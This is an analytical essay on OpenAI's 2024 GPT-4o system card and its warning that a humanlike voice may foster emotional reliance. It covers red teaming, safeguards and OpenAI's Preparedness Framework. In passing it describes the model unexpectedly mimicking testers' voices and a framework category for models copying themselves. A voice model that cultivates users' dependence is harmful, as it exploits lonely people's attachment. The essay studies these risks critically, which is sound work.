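# OpenAI's 2024 warning about emotional reliance on GPT-4o's voice, and what happened to the product

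## GPT-4o, its voice and the report that came with it

GPT-4o is an artificial intelligence model that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model takes in text, sound, images and video and can produce text, sound and images. OpenAI used its sound abilities to build Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature that lets people talk with the model aloud, and released it to the first subscribers in July 2024. On 8 August the company published a safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which warned that a humanlike voice might lead people to treat the model as a person and come to depend on it emotionally.

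### From three models to one

Before GPT-4o, people could already talk to ChatGPT through Voice Mode, a chain of three models that OpenAI described in its launch post, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). The first model turned the user's speech into text, the second, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, identified the first and third models as Whisper and tts-1.

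If someone said "I'm fine" in a voice close to tears, GPT-4 received only those two words from Whisper, so its reply suited a person who was fine. tts-1 then read the reply aloud with no information about how the user had sounded. OpenAI said that the language model could not pick up tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and that it could not laugh, sing or express emotion. Pacing was lost too, because a plain transcript doesn't record long hesitations. Each stage also had to wait for the one before it, and the delays added up to an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

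GPT-4o is a speech-to-speech model, which means it takes in sound and produces sound directly. OpenAI trained a single neural network on text, images and audio together, so the model can reply without first transcribing the user's voice. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, said that this made replies faster and that "the emotion doesn't get lost in this pipeline", according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024). At the public demonstration, Chen asked ChatGPT for help with his nerves. It advised him to breathe deeply, and when he hyperventilated, it told him to slow down because he was not a vacuum cleaner. The old chain, which relied on a transcript, would have had very little to respond to, since heavy breathing contains no words.

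OpenAI released GPT-4o for text and images on the day of the announcement but held the new voice back. The ChatGPT app offered both "4o" and a voice button, and Willison pointed out that many people therefore assumed they were hearing the voice from the demonstration. They were hearing the old chain with GPT-4o in the middle, so "talking to GPT-4o" in June 2024 usually meant something quite different from Advanced Voice Mode. Willison also noted that ChatGPT's voice still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until OpenAI replaced it with a system called GPT-Live in July 2026.

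GPT-4o's voice came close to human conversation in tone and speed, but much less so in turn-taking. Users could interrupt Advanced Voice Mode, but the conversation still ran in turns, and interruption improved less than the demonstration suggested. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explained in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a tiny separate model, the turn detector, had to estimate when the user had finished before the large model could begin. A wrong estimate either cut the user off or delayed the reply. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-Live* that the detector relied on silence, so a pause for thought or a noise in the room could trigger a reply at the wrong moment. GPT-Live has no such detector because it is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time.

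### Why a third of a second matters

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's response time as 232 milliseconds at best and 320 on average, and described this as similar to a human's. The comparison is fair. The usual gap between two people's turns is about 200 milliseconds, according to Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. People can reply that quickly only by predicting how the other person's sentence will end and planning a reply in advance. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives figures from a comparison of ten spoken languages, in which answers to yes-or-no questions came after 208 milliseconds on average, ranging from about 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. GPT-4o's average falls within that range, while the old Voice Mode's response times were far outside it.

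People also read meaning into gaps. Templeton and colleagues recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Each participant then watched the recording and rated, moment by moment, how connected they had felt. The researchers counted any gap over two seconds as long. Strangers felt less connected going into a long gap and even less connected coming out of it, and the more long gaps a conversation had, the less they enjoyed it. Friends, however, felt more connected as they entered a long gap. Both average delays for the old Voice Mode were longer than two seconds, so a new user, who presumably starts out as something like a stranger, routinely got awkward silences.

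Those conversations were between humans. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing with machines in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*. They had 54 people talk aloud in virtual reality to nine characters, each running on a language model and replying after a delay of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants felt less absorbed, formed a worse impression of the character and were less willing to talk to it again at the longest delay than at the shortest. As their favourite, 31 of the 54 chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds. Having the character say "Hmm, let's see" made the wait seem shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings.

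This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't directly cover GPT-4o. The fastest condition was still more than four times slower than GPT-4o's average, and wanting another conversation is much weaker than depending on one. Faster replies aren't always better received, either. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants rated a language model's replies as more thoughtful when they came after 9 to 20 seconds than after 2. The two findings are compatible, because people may take a delay as a sign of care when they want a considered answer, but probably not when they want company.

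OpenAI's figures may also slightly understate the delay users experience. The launch post does not make clear whether the 320 milliseconds include the turn detector's wait or the trip across the internet. Two other OpenAI engineers, Zhang and McDonald (2026), write in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* that users hear network delays "immediately as awkward pauses". Even so, a drop from several seconds to well under one is large enough to make the exchange feel like a different kind of activity.

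### What a system card is

A system card is a report that a developer writes and publishes on a model's risks, the tests it ran on them and the safeguards it applied. The company selling the model therefore also chooses which risks to discuss and how to measure them. OpenAI presented the GPT-4o card as "an end-to-end safety assessment". It covers the training data, the work of outside testers, risks from the new voice with the safeguard against each, and tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, contributed their own assessments. The warning about emotional reliance appears in the final part, on effects on society.

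To test spoken conversation, OpenAI had a speech generator read its existing written tests to GPT-4o, then scored only the text of the answers. It examined the sound only where it had to, such as to check whether the model was copying someone's voice. This method let the company reuse a large stock of tests, but it left out tone, which the new model preserved and the old chain had lost. A harmless sentence would get the same score whether the voice was flat or tender. OpenAI acknowledged that text misses some properties of audio, though its examples were background noises, sound effects and unexpected voices.

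OpenAI published the card under voluntary commitments that it and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023. It posted the full text on its website as *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies promised to test significant new models with outside experts and to publish reports on them, including safety tests, limitations and risks to society. The text gives fairness and bias as examples of such risks but does not mention emotional attachment, so OpenAI deserves some credit for raising it unprompted.

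It is debatable whether the promise covered GPT-4o, because it applied only to models "overall more powerful" than any already released, including GPT-4. OpenAI said GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and did better on other languages, images and sound. The commitments did not specify who would decide whether that made it more powerful overall.

Voluntary commitments in general have that weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 points using what each had made public. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, though it lost points for its reporting of limitations and appropriate uses. A high score shows that a company published the right things, but it is much weaker evidence that the company did anything differently. Wang and colleagues observe that voluntary measures carry no penalties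 and often no monitoring, and that a company can appear to take significant action while changing nothing. They want companies to show whether they acted differently because of the promise, which is a good standard for a warning too. In August 2024, OpenAI was working from the promise alone. It has since published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that deals with specific regulatory obligations, including model reporting.

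### Four terms

Anthropomorphism, which OpenAI's system card calls "anthropomorphization", means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It is usually harmless, as when a driver scolds a car that won't start or a ChatGPT user apologises for interrupting.

Emotional reliance, which is more serious, is an unhealthy emotional dependence on a chatbot or attachment to it. For example, someone might stop phoning friends in the evening because the chatbot is easier company, and panic when the service goes down. Either can occur without the other. The driver doesn't look to the car for comfort, and a person could rely heavily on a chatbot while knowing that it is software. So evidence that a voice makes ChatGPT seem more human isn't by itself evidence that the voice makes people dependent.

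Red teaming means having testers try to bring out a model's harmful or unexpected behaviour before release. A tester might play GPT-4o a recording of a stranger and ask who is speaking, to see whether the model will name a private person. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, from early March to late June 2024. At first, ten people tried single exchanges on an early version, and by the end 65 people were holding live conversations in the iPhone app. Their list of risks included anthropomorphism.

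A mitigation is a change a developer makes to the model or the surrounding system to reduce a named risk. In the case of the stranger's recording, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, and the share it correctly refused rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one.

### What a warning can do

A warning can lead a company to change a product before release, or later, when the company has learned more or come under pressure. It can also lead only to research, or be a disclaimer that changes nothing.

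Another risk in the GPT-4o card is a clear example of the first outcome. During testing, the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. In one recording published by OpenAI, it exclaims "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to keep to preset voices made with actors. It also added a classifier, a program that checks the outgoing sound and stops it if the voice is not the chosen one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but it cut off some conversations unnecessarily when people were not speaking English.

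An outsider can connect that risk to those changes because OpenAI gave the reason for them, they were in place by the time the card came out, and the classifier has no obvious purpose except to stop the wrong voice. The same kinds of evidence would help connect a change to the risk of emotional reliance, though each can mislead. A safeguard may reduce a risk by accident. OpenAI told the early version of Advanced Voice Mode not to sing, which probably made it a little less humanlike, but the stated reason was copyright. A change that follows a warning may have come from a lawsuit or complaints, while a change made before publication may still reflect the same worry, since red teamers were working on GPT-4o two months before the public had heard of it.

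A test that could have stopped the launch would be stronger evidence than any of these. The company would have to name the risk, measure it, and decide beforehand what result would prevent release. Even the voice-imitation case falls short, because OpenAI published the classifier's results without saying what result would have been too poor for release. The last outcome, that a warning changed nothing, is the hardest to establish. Companies change their products without announcing it, so an outsider who finds no change can say only that OpenAI has not shown one.

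## What the system card said about emotional reliance

OpenAI's warning about GPT-4o's voice takes up six short paragraphs near the end of the system card, under the heading "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". OpenAI published the card nine days after it began releasing Advanced Voice Mode to its first subscribers. It had much more evidence for some of the warning's claims than for others.

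### The warning, claim by claim

OpenAI began by defining anthropomorphization and said that GPT-4o's audio abilities may heighten the risk of it, because they make talking to the model more like talking to a person. It didn't define emotional reliance, a phrase that appears only in the heading and the last sentence. Readers couldn't tell whether it meant enjoying the chatbot's company, preferring it to friends or being unable to do without it. A company also can't count cases of something it hasn't defined. OpenAI more or less conceded that it lacked a clear definition when it wrote that further studies would help it "more concretely define this risk area".

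Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently (the usual term is "hallucinations"), and people sometimes believe them. OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice may make this worse by producing "increasingly miscalibrated trust", meaning trust that doesn't match how reliable the model is. If GPT-4o gives the wrong dose of a medicine, for example, someone who hears it in a calm, confident voice may be less inclined to check than someone who reads it. This could happen in a first conversation, before the person has formed any attachment to the model. OpenAI cited a 2024 paper by Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, whose title asks whether voice fidelity is a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own interests. It also cited a 2011 handbook chapter by Waber and colleagues on social signals in speech, which long predates spoken conversation with large language models.

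During early testing, OpenAI saw some people use language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". Its one example was "This is our last day together." The company said these instances appeared benign but called for more investigation into how such effects might develop over longer periods. The warning contains no other observations of users, and the rest of it is earlier research or conjecture.

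OpenAI conjectured that people might form social relationships with the AI and so need less human contact. It thought this could benefit lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships, presumably for the worse, though it didn't say so. In a footnote, it added that people might form such relationships "out of preference, or lack of optionality". One person might talk to ChatGPT because she likes it better than her friends, and another because he has nobody to ring. This distinction deserved more than a footnote. The man may well be better off with a chatbot than with silence, at least for a while, whereas the woman is giving up time with her friends. Both could spend the same number of hours with Advanced Voice Mode, so you couldn't tell from hours of use alone who was coming to harm.

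OpenAI also suggested that long use might influence social norms. Its models are deferential and let users interrupt and "take the mic" at any moment, which would be rude between people. The concern is that someone who regularly interrupts a voice that never objects might start doing it to colleagues. OpenAI cited no evidence that the habit carries over, and it may not. People give satnavs blunt commands without talking to their families that way. OpenAI raised the concern even though it had promoted interruption as a strength of the new voice in May.

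OpenAI also wrote that a model which completes tasks and remembers details about the user creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". This wording is firmer than the rest of the warning, where nearly everything "may" or "might" happen. It is also the most candid sentence of the warning, because OpenAI concedes there that the qualities that make the product good may also make people depend on it. If that is right, a safeguard such as having ChatGPT forget its users between conversations would probably reduce dependence, but many people would like the product less. OpenAI added memory to Advanced Voice Mode only later, so this part of the warning was about a future product.

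OpenAI cited a 2023 article by Pentina, Guo and Fan, *Friend, mentor, lover*, for the link between memory and dependence. The article's subtitle is a question about whether engagement with chatbots leads to psychological dependence. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI cited a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, as research on attachment. Researchers had therefore studied the problem before August 2024, and OpenAI knew their work.

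In its last sentence, the company said it intended to study emotional reliance further, along with how "deeper integration" of its features with audio may drive behaviour. It didn't specify a date, a method, or what findings would lead it to change the product. It also seems to have assumed that the deeper integration would happen. However, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that Advanced Voice Mode inspired OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being.

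### "This is our last day together"

The tester's remark became the best-known line of the card, but it is quite weak evidence. OpenAI did not say who made it, how long that person had used the model, or how often other testers said something similar. It also left out GPT-4o's reply, which would have been at least as informative. A claim that it would miss the tester, unlike a cheerful goodbye, would point to a fault in the product.

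The remark could have come from a tester who had grown fond of the voice, or equally from one who was stating, perhaps lightheartedly, that their access was about to end. It could also have been a deliberate test. OpenAI had asked its red teamers to look into "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks", and a sentimental farewell is an obvious way to check whether a model will respond in kind.

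Journalists mostly interpreted the testers' remark about their last day together as fondness. *OpenAI worries its ChatGPT AI voice may charm users* (Chapman, 2024), a report for the news agency AFP, described testers "lamenting aloud" that it was their last day together. Sigal Samuel's *People are falling in love with — and getting addicted to — AI voices* (2024), published in Vox, described an emotional relationship that users "seemed sad to relinquish". OpenAI had not mentioned lamenting or sadness. A review of the field, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the remark as an example of speech "conveying a sense of emotional connection", although OpenAI had written only that such language might indicate one.

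The tester may still have meant the line fondly. OpenAI's staff had context that outsiders lack, and they chose this line from everything the testers said to illustrate the risk, so they presumably took it as more than a pleasantry.

OpenAI could probably have given a frequency as well. It says that in the last phase of outside testing, people used an internal tool to review and tag the conversations. Counting the ones with affectionate language would have taken some work, but not a new kind of research. What OpenAI published is consistent with three such conversations in 50,000, which would be a curiosity, or three in 50, which would be alarming in a group of people who were there to find faults.

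### What four months of testing could find

The outside red teaming ran in four phases. Ten people took part in the first. In the second, 30 people tested versions with the first safeguards, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards in longer conversations. All three groups used the model through an internal tool. In the fourth phase, 65 testers used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, the only phase for which OpenAI lists real-time conversation. So for most of the testing period, nobody outside the company had the experience the warning is about, a voice on your own phone that answers almost at once.

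The testers came from 29 countries and reported expertise in fields including psychology, anthropology and human-computer interaction, so some were well placed to notice attachment. Attachment was a small part of their task, though. OpenAI asked them to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards in areas including erotic content, fraud, copyright and conspiracy theories. The company also drew on "internal user testing", presumably by its own staff, but did not say how many people took part or for how long.

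Red teaming is good at showing that something can happen. A single recording of GPT-4o imitating a tester's voice proves that the fault exists, and engineers can replay it until they understand it. Dependence is harder to detect this way because it is a change in a person that builds up over weeks. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, ask them at the beginning and the end how lonely they felt and how often they saw friends, and compare them with people who had typed to the chatbot or not used it. The red teaming had no such starting measurement and no comparison group. Testers trying to trick the model into naming a stranger were also in a different frame of mind from someone who opens the app late at night because they feel alone.

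A clean result from red teaming would also be weak evidence against a harm of this kind, because a small group of testers could easily miss it. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would become seriously dependent on the voice. The chance that a group of 65 testers includes even one such person is 1 − 0.999^65, or about 6%, yet a product with ten million users would have 10,000 of them. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance would be 1 − 0.99^65, or about 48%. These rates are invented, and the calculation overstates the chance of detection, since it assumes that testers resemble the public, that they used the app for long enough and that somebody would have noticed the problem.

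The same limits apply to OpenAI's judgement that the instances "appear benign". They probably were benign at the time, but a harmful attachment could easily sound like a harmless one in its early stage, and the difference would show only over time.

OpenAI seems to have understood this, because it asked for studies of "more diverse user populations, with more varied needs and desires", but it didn't wait for them. In the company's defence, people can only observe a product's slow effects once it is in use. OpenAI describes its general approach as iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, monitoring it and updating the safeguards. That is a sensible way to learn about effects that are mild and easy to reverse. However, OpenAI could have given the finished voice to a few hundred volunteers for a month before selling the feature. It had the means to follow people over time, since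 its own experiment on political persuasion surveyed participants again after a week.

### How OpenAI handled the other voice risks

For most of the risks that came with the new voice, OpenAI described the problem, built a safeguard and published a result. For speaker identification, for example, it decided which requests the model should refuse, such as naming a stranger from a recording, and which it should answer, such as attributing a famous quotation to Abraham Lincoln when a random person reads it out. It scored an early version on both kinds of request and scored the model again after training, so outsiders can see how well the safeguard worked and how often the model still failed on permitted requests. Correct refusals rose, and correct answers to permitted requests went from 70% to 83%, which means the released model still got about one in six of those wrong.

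OpenAI also published recall and precision for the classifier that detects when GPT-4o speaks in the wrong voice. Recall, the share of wrong voices it caught, was 1.0. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so four or five of every 100 alarms were false.

| Risk | Safeguard | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Preset voices, and a classifier that stops any other | Recall 1.0; precision 0.96 in English, 0.95 in other languages |
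| Identifying a speaker by voice | Training to refuse | Correct refusals up from 0.83 to 0.98; correct answers up from 0.70 to 0.83 |
| Guessing traits such as intelligence or accent | Training to refuse or to hedge | Accuracy up from 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Disallowed content in speech | Moderation of transcripts | Safe replies: 0.93 in the main text, 1.0 in the appendix |
| Erotic and violent speech | Blocking of requests | None |
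| Copyrighted content | Training to refuse, music filters, no singing | None |
| Emotional reliance | None | None |

The first six rows come from OpenAI's own table of risks and mitigations, which does not include emotional reliance. Each of those six risks had at least a safeguard, but two, like emotional reliance, had no score. The scores that exist are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. For disallowed content, OpenAI gave two different figures in the same document without explaining the difference.

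Under "other known risks and limitations", the system card also lists problems for which safeguards were "nascent or still in development", including false information spoken persuasively, foreign languages spoken in a non-native accent, and safety behaviour that weakened when there was background noise or an interruption. Emotional reliance isn't on this list either. Thin evidence can't be the reason, because OpenAI included the background noise problem while calling its evidence for it "anecdotal".

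OpenAI put the warning under "Societal Impacts", beside passages on health, science and underrepresented languages. That placement is reasonable, since a change in how people treat each other is larger than anything visible in one reply. Topics in this part of the card could still be measured, and OpenAI reported 22 tests of medical knowledge and several tables of scores in African languages there. Those figures measured GPT-4o's performance, which was mostly good, but OpenAI gave no figures for the possible harm from emotional reliance.

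OpenAI also gave emotional reliance less prominence on its website than in the PDF. The web version opens with an overview that names five of the risks OpenAI had evaluated, and emotional reliance isn't among them. At the end of the PDF, OpenAI invited research on "risks related to anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance", but in the web version it invited research on "impacts related to anthropomorphism of AI". This may just be careless editing of two drafts, but people who read only the opening and close of the web page would not have come across emotional reliance.

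OpenAI could have treated emotional reliance partly as it treated speaker identification. Dependence takes weeks to develop, but the model's contribution to it can be seen in each reply. Testers could have written a few hundred lonely or affectionate messages and checked whether GPT-4o claimed to have feelings, urged the person to stay or mentioned other people in their life. OpenAI could then have trained the model and repeated the test, as it did with requests to identify a stranger.

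OpenAI could have set a rough standard for replies to affectionate messages and measured how often GPT-4o met it. This would have been harder than testing requests to name a stranger, which have a correct response. A fond goodbye doesn't, and a cold reply might harm a lonely person. Because OpenAI scored transcripts, the test would also have missed a tender tone of voice, which may be half the problem. But the company had already dealt with something similar. There is no single right reply when a user asks what accent a speaker has, so OpenAI chose a cautious wording, trained the model to use it and measured how often it did. People could have disputed a similar standard for affectionate messages, but it would have produced a figure for outsiders to debate and OpenAI to improve.

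### The first reactions

Rick Claypool and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, raised the issue before OpenAI did. They wrote to the company after the May demonstration, when it had promised the system card but not yet published it. Their *Letter to OpenAI Urging the Suspension of Voice Mode* said that the humanlike design was "likely to lead users to develop deep, emotional attachments", since cruder chatbots had already done so. They asked OpenAI to suspend the feature indefinitely and to release nothing like it without extensive public testing and "conclusive evidence that consequential social harm can be avoided", a standard few new consumer products could meet. Their point about competition was more modest and probably stronger. They wrote that Google had decided against humanlike voices for its assistant and would find it hard to keep to that decision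 if OpenAI's voice became popular.

By August, OpenAI and its critics largely agreed that the risk existed but disagreed about what followed from it. Claypool and Weissman also worried that a company might exploit attachment once it had formed, a concern OpenAI's warning left out. They pointed to research in which people gave away more personal information when speaking to a machine than when typing.

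When the card came out, people mostly praised OpenAI for publishing it. Specialists who read it closely did not necessarily regard the warning about emotional reliance as the important part. Willison (2024) welcomed the card's "fascinating new details" the same day, but the only part of the warning he picked out was the passage on interruption, which he summarised as a concern about users developing bad habits. On the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, opened with "At last. Yay OpenAI for publishing this." His detailed comments were all about the tests for severe dangers, and he complained that the outside assessments came only after the text version of GPT-4o was public. He didn't mention emotional reliance.

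In *OpenAI worries people may become emotionally reliant on its new ChatGPT voice*, Duffy wrote for CNN that technology companies were racing to release AI tools before anyone understood the implications. She quoted Liesel Sharabi, who studies communication and technology at Arizona State University and was worried about people forming deep connections with a product that keeps changing and might not last. Sharabi had said this in June, so she was commenting on chatbots in general, not on OpenAI's findings. Chapman, reporting for AFP, quoted Alon Yamin, the head of a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, who asked whether it was time to pause and consider the effect on human relationships.

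Samuel's Vox article, to which the University of Edinburgh says the philosopher Shannon Vallor contributed, was the harshest. Samuel called the release of such products "a psychological experiment on a massive scale" and wrote that emotional reliance was no longer hypothetical. She also compared the dependence OpenAI had described to addiction, and quoted its chief technology officer's remark that chatbots with a voice could become "extremely addictive". Low (2024) reposted part of the article as *OpenAI Warns AI Voice Can "Become Extremely Addictive And We Become Enslaved"*, a headline that made the executive's remark sound like the company's formal finding. OpenAI's warning did not use the word "addictive". The charge of experimenting on the public is better supported than the comparison to addiction, because OpenAI itself had said it needed to study more varied users over longer periods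 to learn the effects.

Blase Ur, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies how people interact with computers, read the card and discussed it with the New York Times for an article that The Star republished as *Can you be emotionally reliant on an AI voice?* (2024). He thought OpenAI had found reasons to be comfortable with the voice and also reasons for concern, and he wasn't sure the testing was "enough". OpenAI seemed to him to be watching for trouble while people used the model, when it should have put safety first in the design. He contrasted this with cars and aircraft, which are tested extensively against external standards that society and experts have agreed on.

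## Why the warning could not stop the release

OpenAI had written its own standard for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set out how the company would test for catastrophic risks and which results would hold a model back. Emotional reliance was not one of those risks, so no finding about it could have blocked GPT-4o under the framework.

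### The release rule in 2024

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act on its own, for instance by acquiring money or copying itself. The company's Preparedness team tested each model in every category and scored it low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

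The team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that OpenAI's leaders appointed from across the company. The group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. The group had no veto. OpenAI wrote that its leaders could decide without the group, so it could not "filibuster".

According to OpenAI, the group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, which made it medium overall. The model passed comfortably, since a high rating for persuasion would have required it to be as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election.

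OpenAI could add categories, and its Preparedness team was responsible for looking for "unknown unknowns" and arguing for their inclusion. To be added, emotional reliance would have had to count as catastrophic, which OpenAI defined as causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". Someone could have argued that even a rare harm would affect many people in a product this popular, but in August 2024 nobody had a real figure for how rare the harm was.

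The rule set only a minimum, so OpenAI could still delay the voice's release or add safeguards for other reasons, as it did when it trained GPT-4o not to identify strangers.

### The voice persuasion experiment

Persuasion was the only tracked category that OpenAI tested in speech as well as in text. In the text tests, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o to articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall but did better in three cases out of twelve, which was enough for a borderline medium rating.

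For the voice test, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Participants either listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured how much this shifted their party preference in a hypothetical choice, then asked them again a week later.

| Format | Shift with AI voice | Shift with human voice | AI shift as share of human shift | AI effect after one week |
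|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.8% |
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% |

OpenAI had defined medium risk as roughly the persuasiveness of a typical article or of a conversation with a randomly chosen person. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions about two thirds as much as conversations with a person, and OpenAI rated its voice low risk. A week later, its influence had almost vanished, and people who had heard its audio clips had moved slightly in the opposite direction, which is probably noise.

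Humans were more persuasive in conversation than in a recording, while GPT-4o was, if anything, slightly less so. The model didn't seem to benefit from live exchange the way people did in this setting, although the gap between its two figures is too small to support much of a conclusion.

This is decent evidence about political persuasion in 2024 but poor evidence about attachment. Participants heard a stranger's voice on a political question, whereas someone who grows attached to Advanced Voice Mode comes back to it day after day, often to talk about their own life. Attachment is also a different outcome from a change of opinion, and either can happen without the other. The follow-up survey measured whether opinions had lasted, but not whether participants missed the voice.

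The comparison with humans is also less reassuring when the risk is attachment. GPT-4o could be much worse company than a friend and still take up more of someone's time, because it is available at any hour and doesn't tire.

OpenAI's 2023 framework had already outlined a test that would have come closer to measuring emotional reliance. It appeared in a mock scorecard, with invented results, that showed what future tests might look like. The test compared how far a model and a human, each acting as a digital "friend" in a long-term conversation, changed someone's political beliefs. It would still have measured political persuasion, but only after something like a friendship had time to develop. OpenAI labelled the scorecard as illustrative, so it broke no promise by testing GPT-4o with people who had no such relationship with it.

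### One week of testing

OpenAI spent little time even on the tests that could block a release. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the new framework's tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

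OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

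These accounts are largely compatible. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did, by a wide margin. The fallback plan also counts in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result would have had a consequence. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, which is worrying for a panel meant to give a second opinion. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said in the Sun Journal that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

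The rushed week before the text version's launch suggests that adding attachment to the list of tracked risks would not have been enough. A useful study of dependence follows people for weeks, and OpenAI had planned its release tests around a launch date that left no time for one. The rush doesn't explain the thin evidence on emotional reliance, though, because OpenAI's outside testers worked on the voice until late June.

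### How OpenAI changed the rule

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, promising a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work, which means GPT-4o's medium score for persuasion had not triggered any action.

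OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It added that it would keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, but this came in the explanation of what the framework no longer covered.

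The new version gives five criteria for tracking a risk:

- There must be a plausible route from the model's capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.
- The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm must be new, in the sense that people could not cause it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
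- The harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Emotional reliance would have difficulty meeting most of these criteria. It could plausibly cause harm, but its severity is unproven, and people had grown attached to simpler chatbots before 2021. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because dependence builds slowly and a company can change its product along the way.

Critics noticed the removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach", according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, was happy overall that the company had updated the document but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was objecting to a different change, which was that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use).

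A risk category related to persuasion returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes this category, "harmful manipulation", mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference. It is the only one of the document's four categories without tiers of severity. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The category does not clearly cover someone who comes to depend on a friendly voice that nobody designed to manipulate them.

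In July 2026 the Safety Advisory Group reviewed GPT-Live, the successor to Advanced Voice Mode. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the group considered biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and concluded that the voice models could not plausibly reach the high threshold in any of them without help from a larger model. The review still did not cover emotional reliance, the risk OpenAI had associated with voice nearly two years earlier. OpenAI tested GPT-Live for it outside the framework, as it had done for a text model in October 2025.

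### What a tracked risk can trigger

A month later, OpenAI showed how much difference tracking a risk makes. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the model's release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had also put its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on models it intended to release. It attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and released it on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview*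 (2026).

OpenAI acted on Astra because it couldn't rule out danger. In August 2024, it couldn't rule out harm from emotional reliance either, but it only promised more research.

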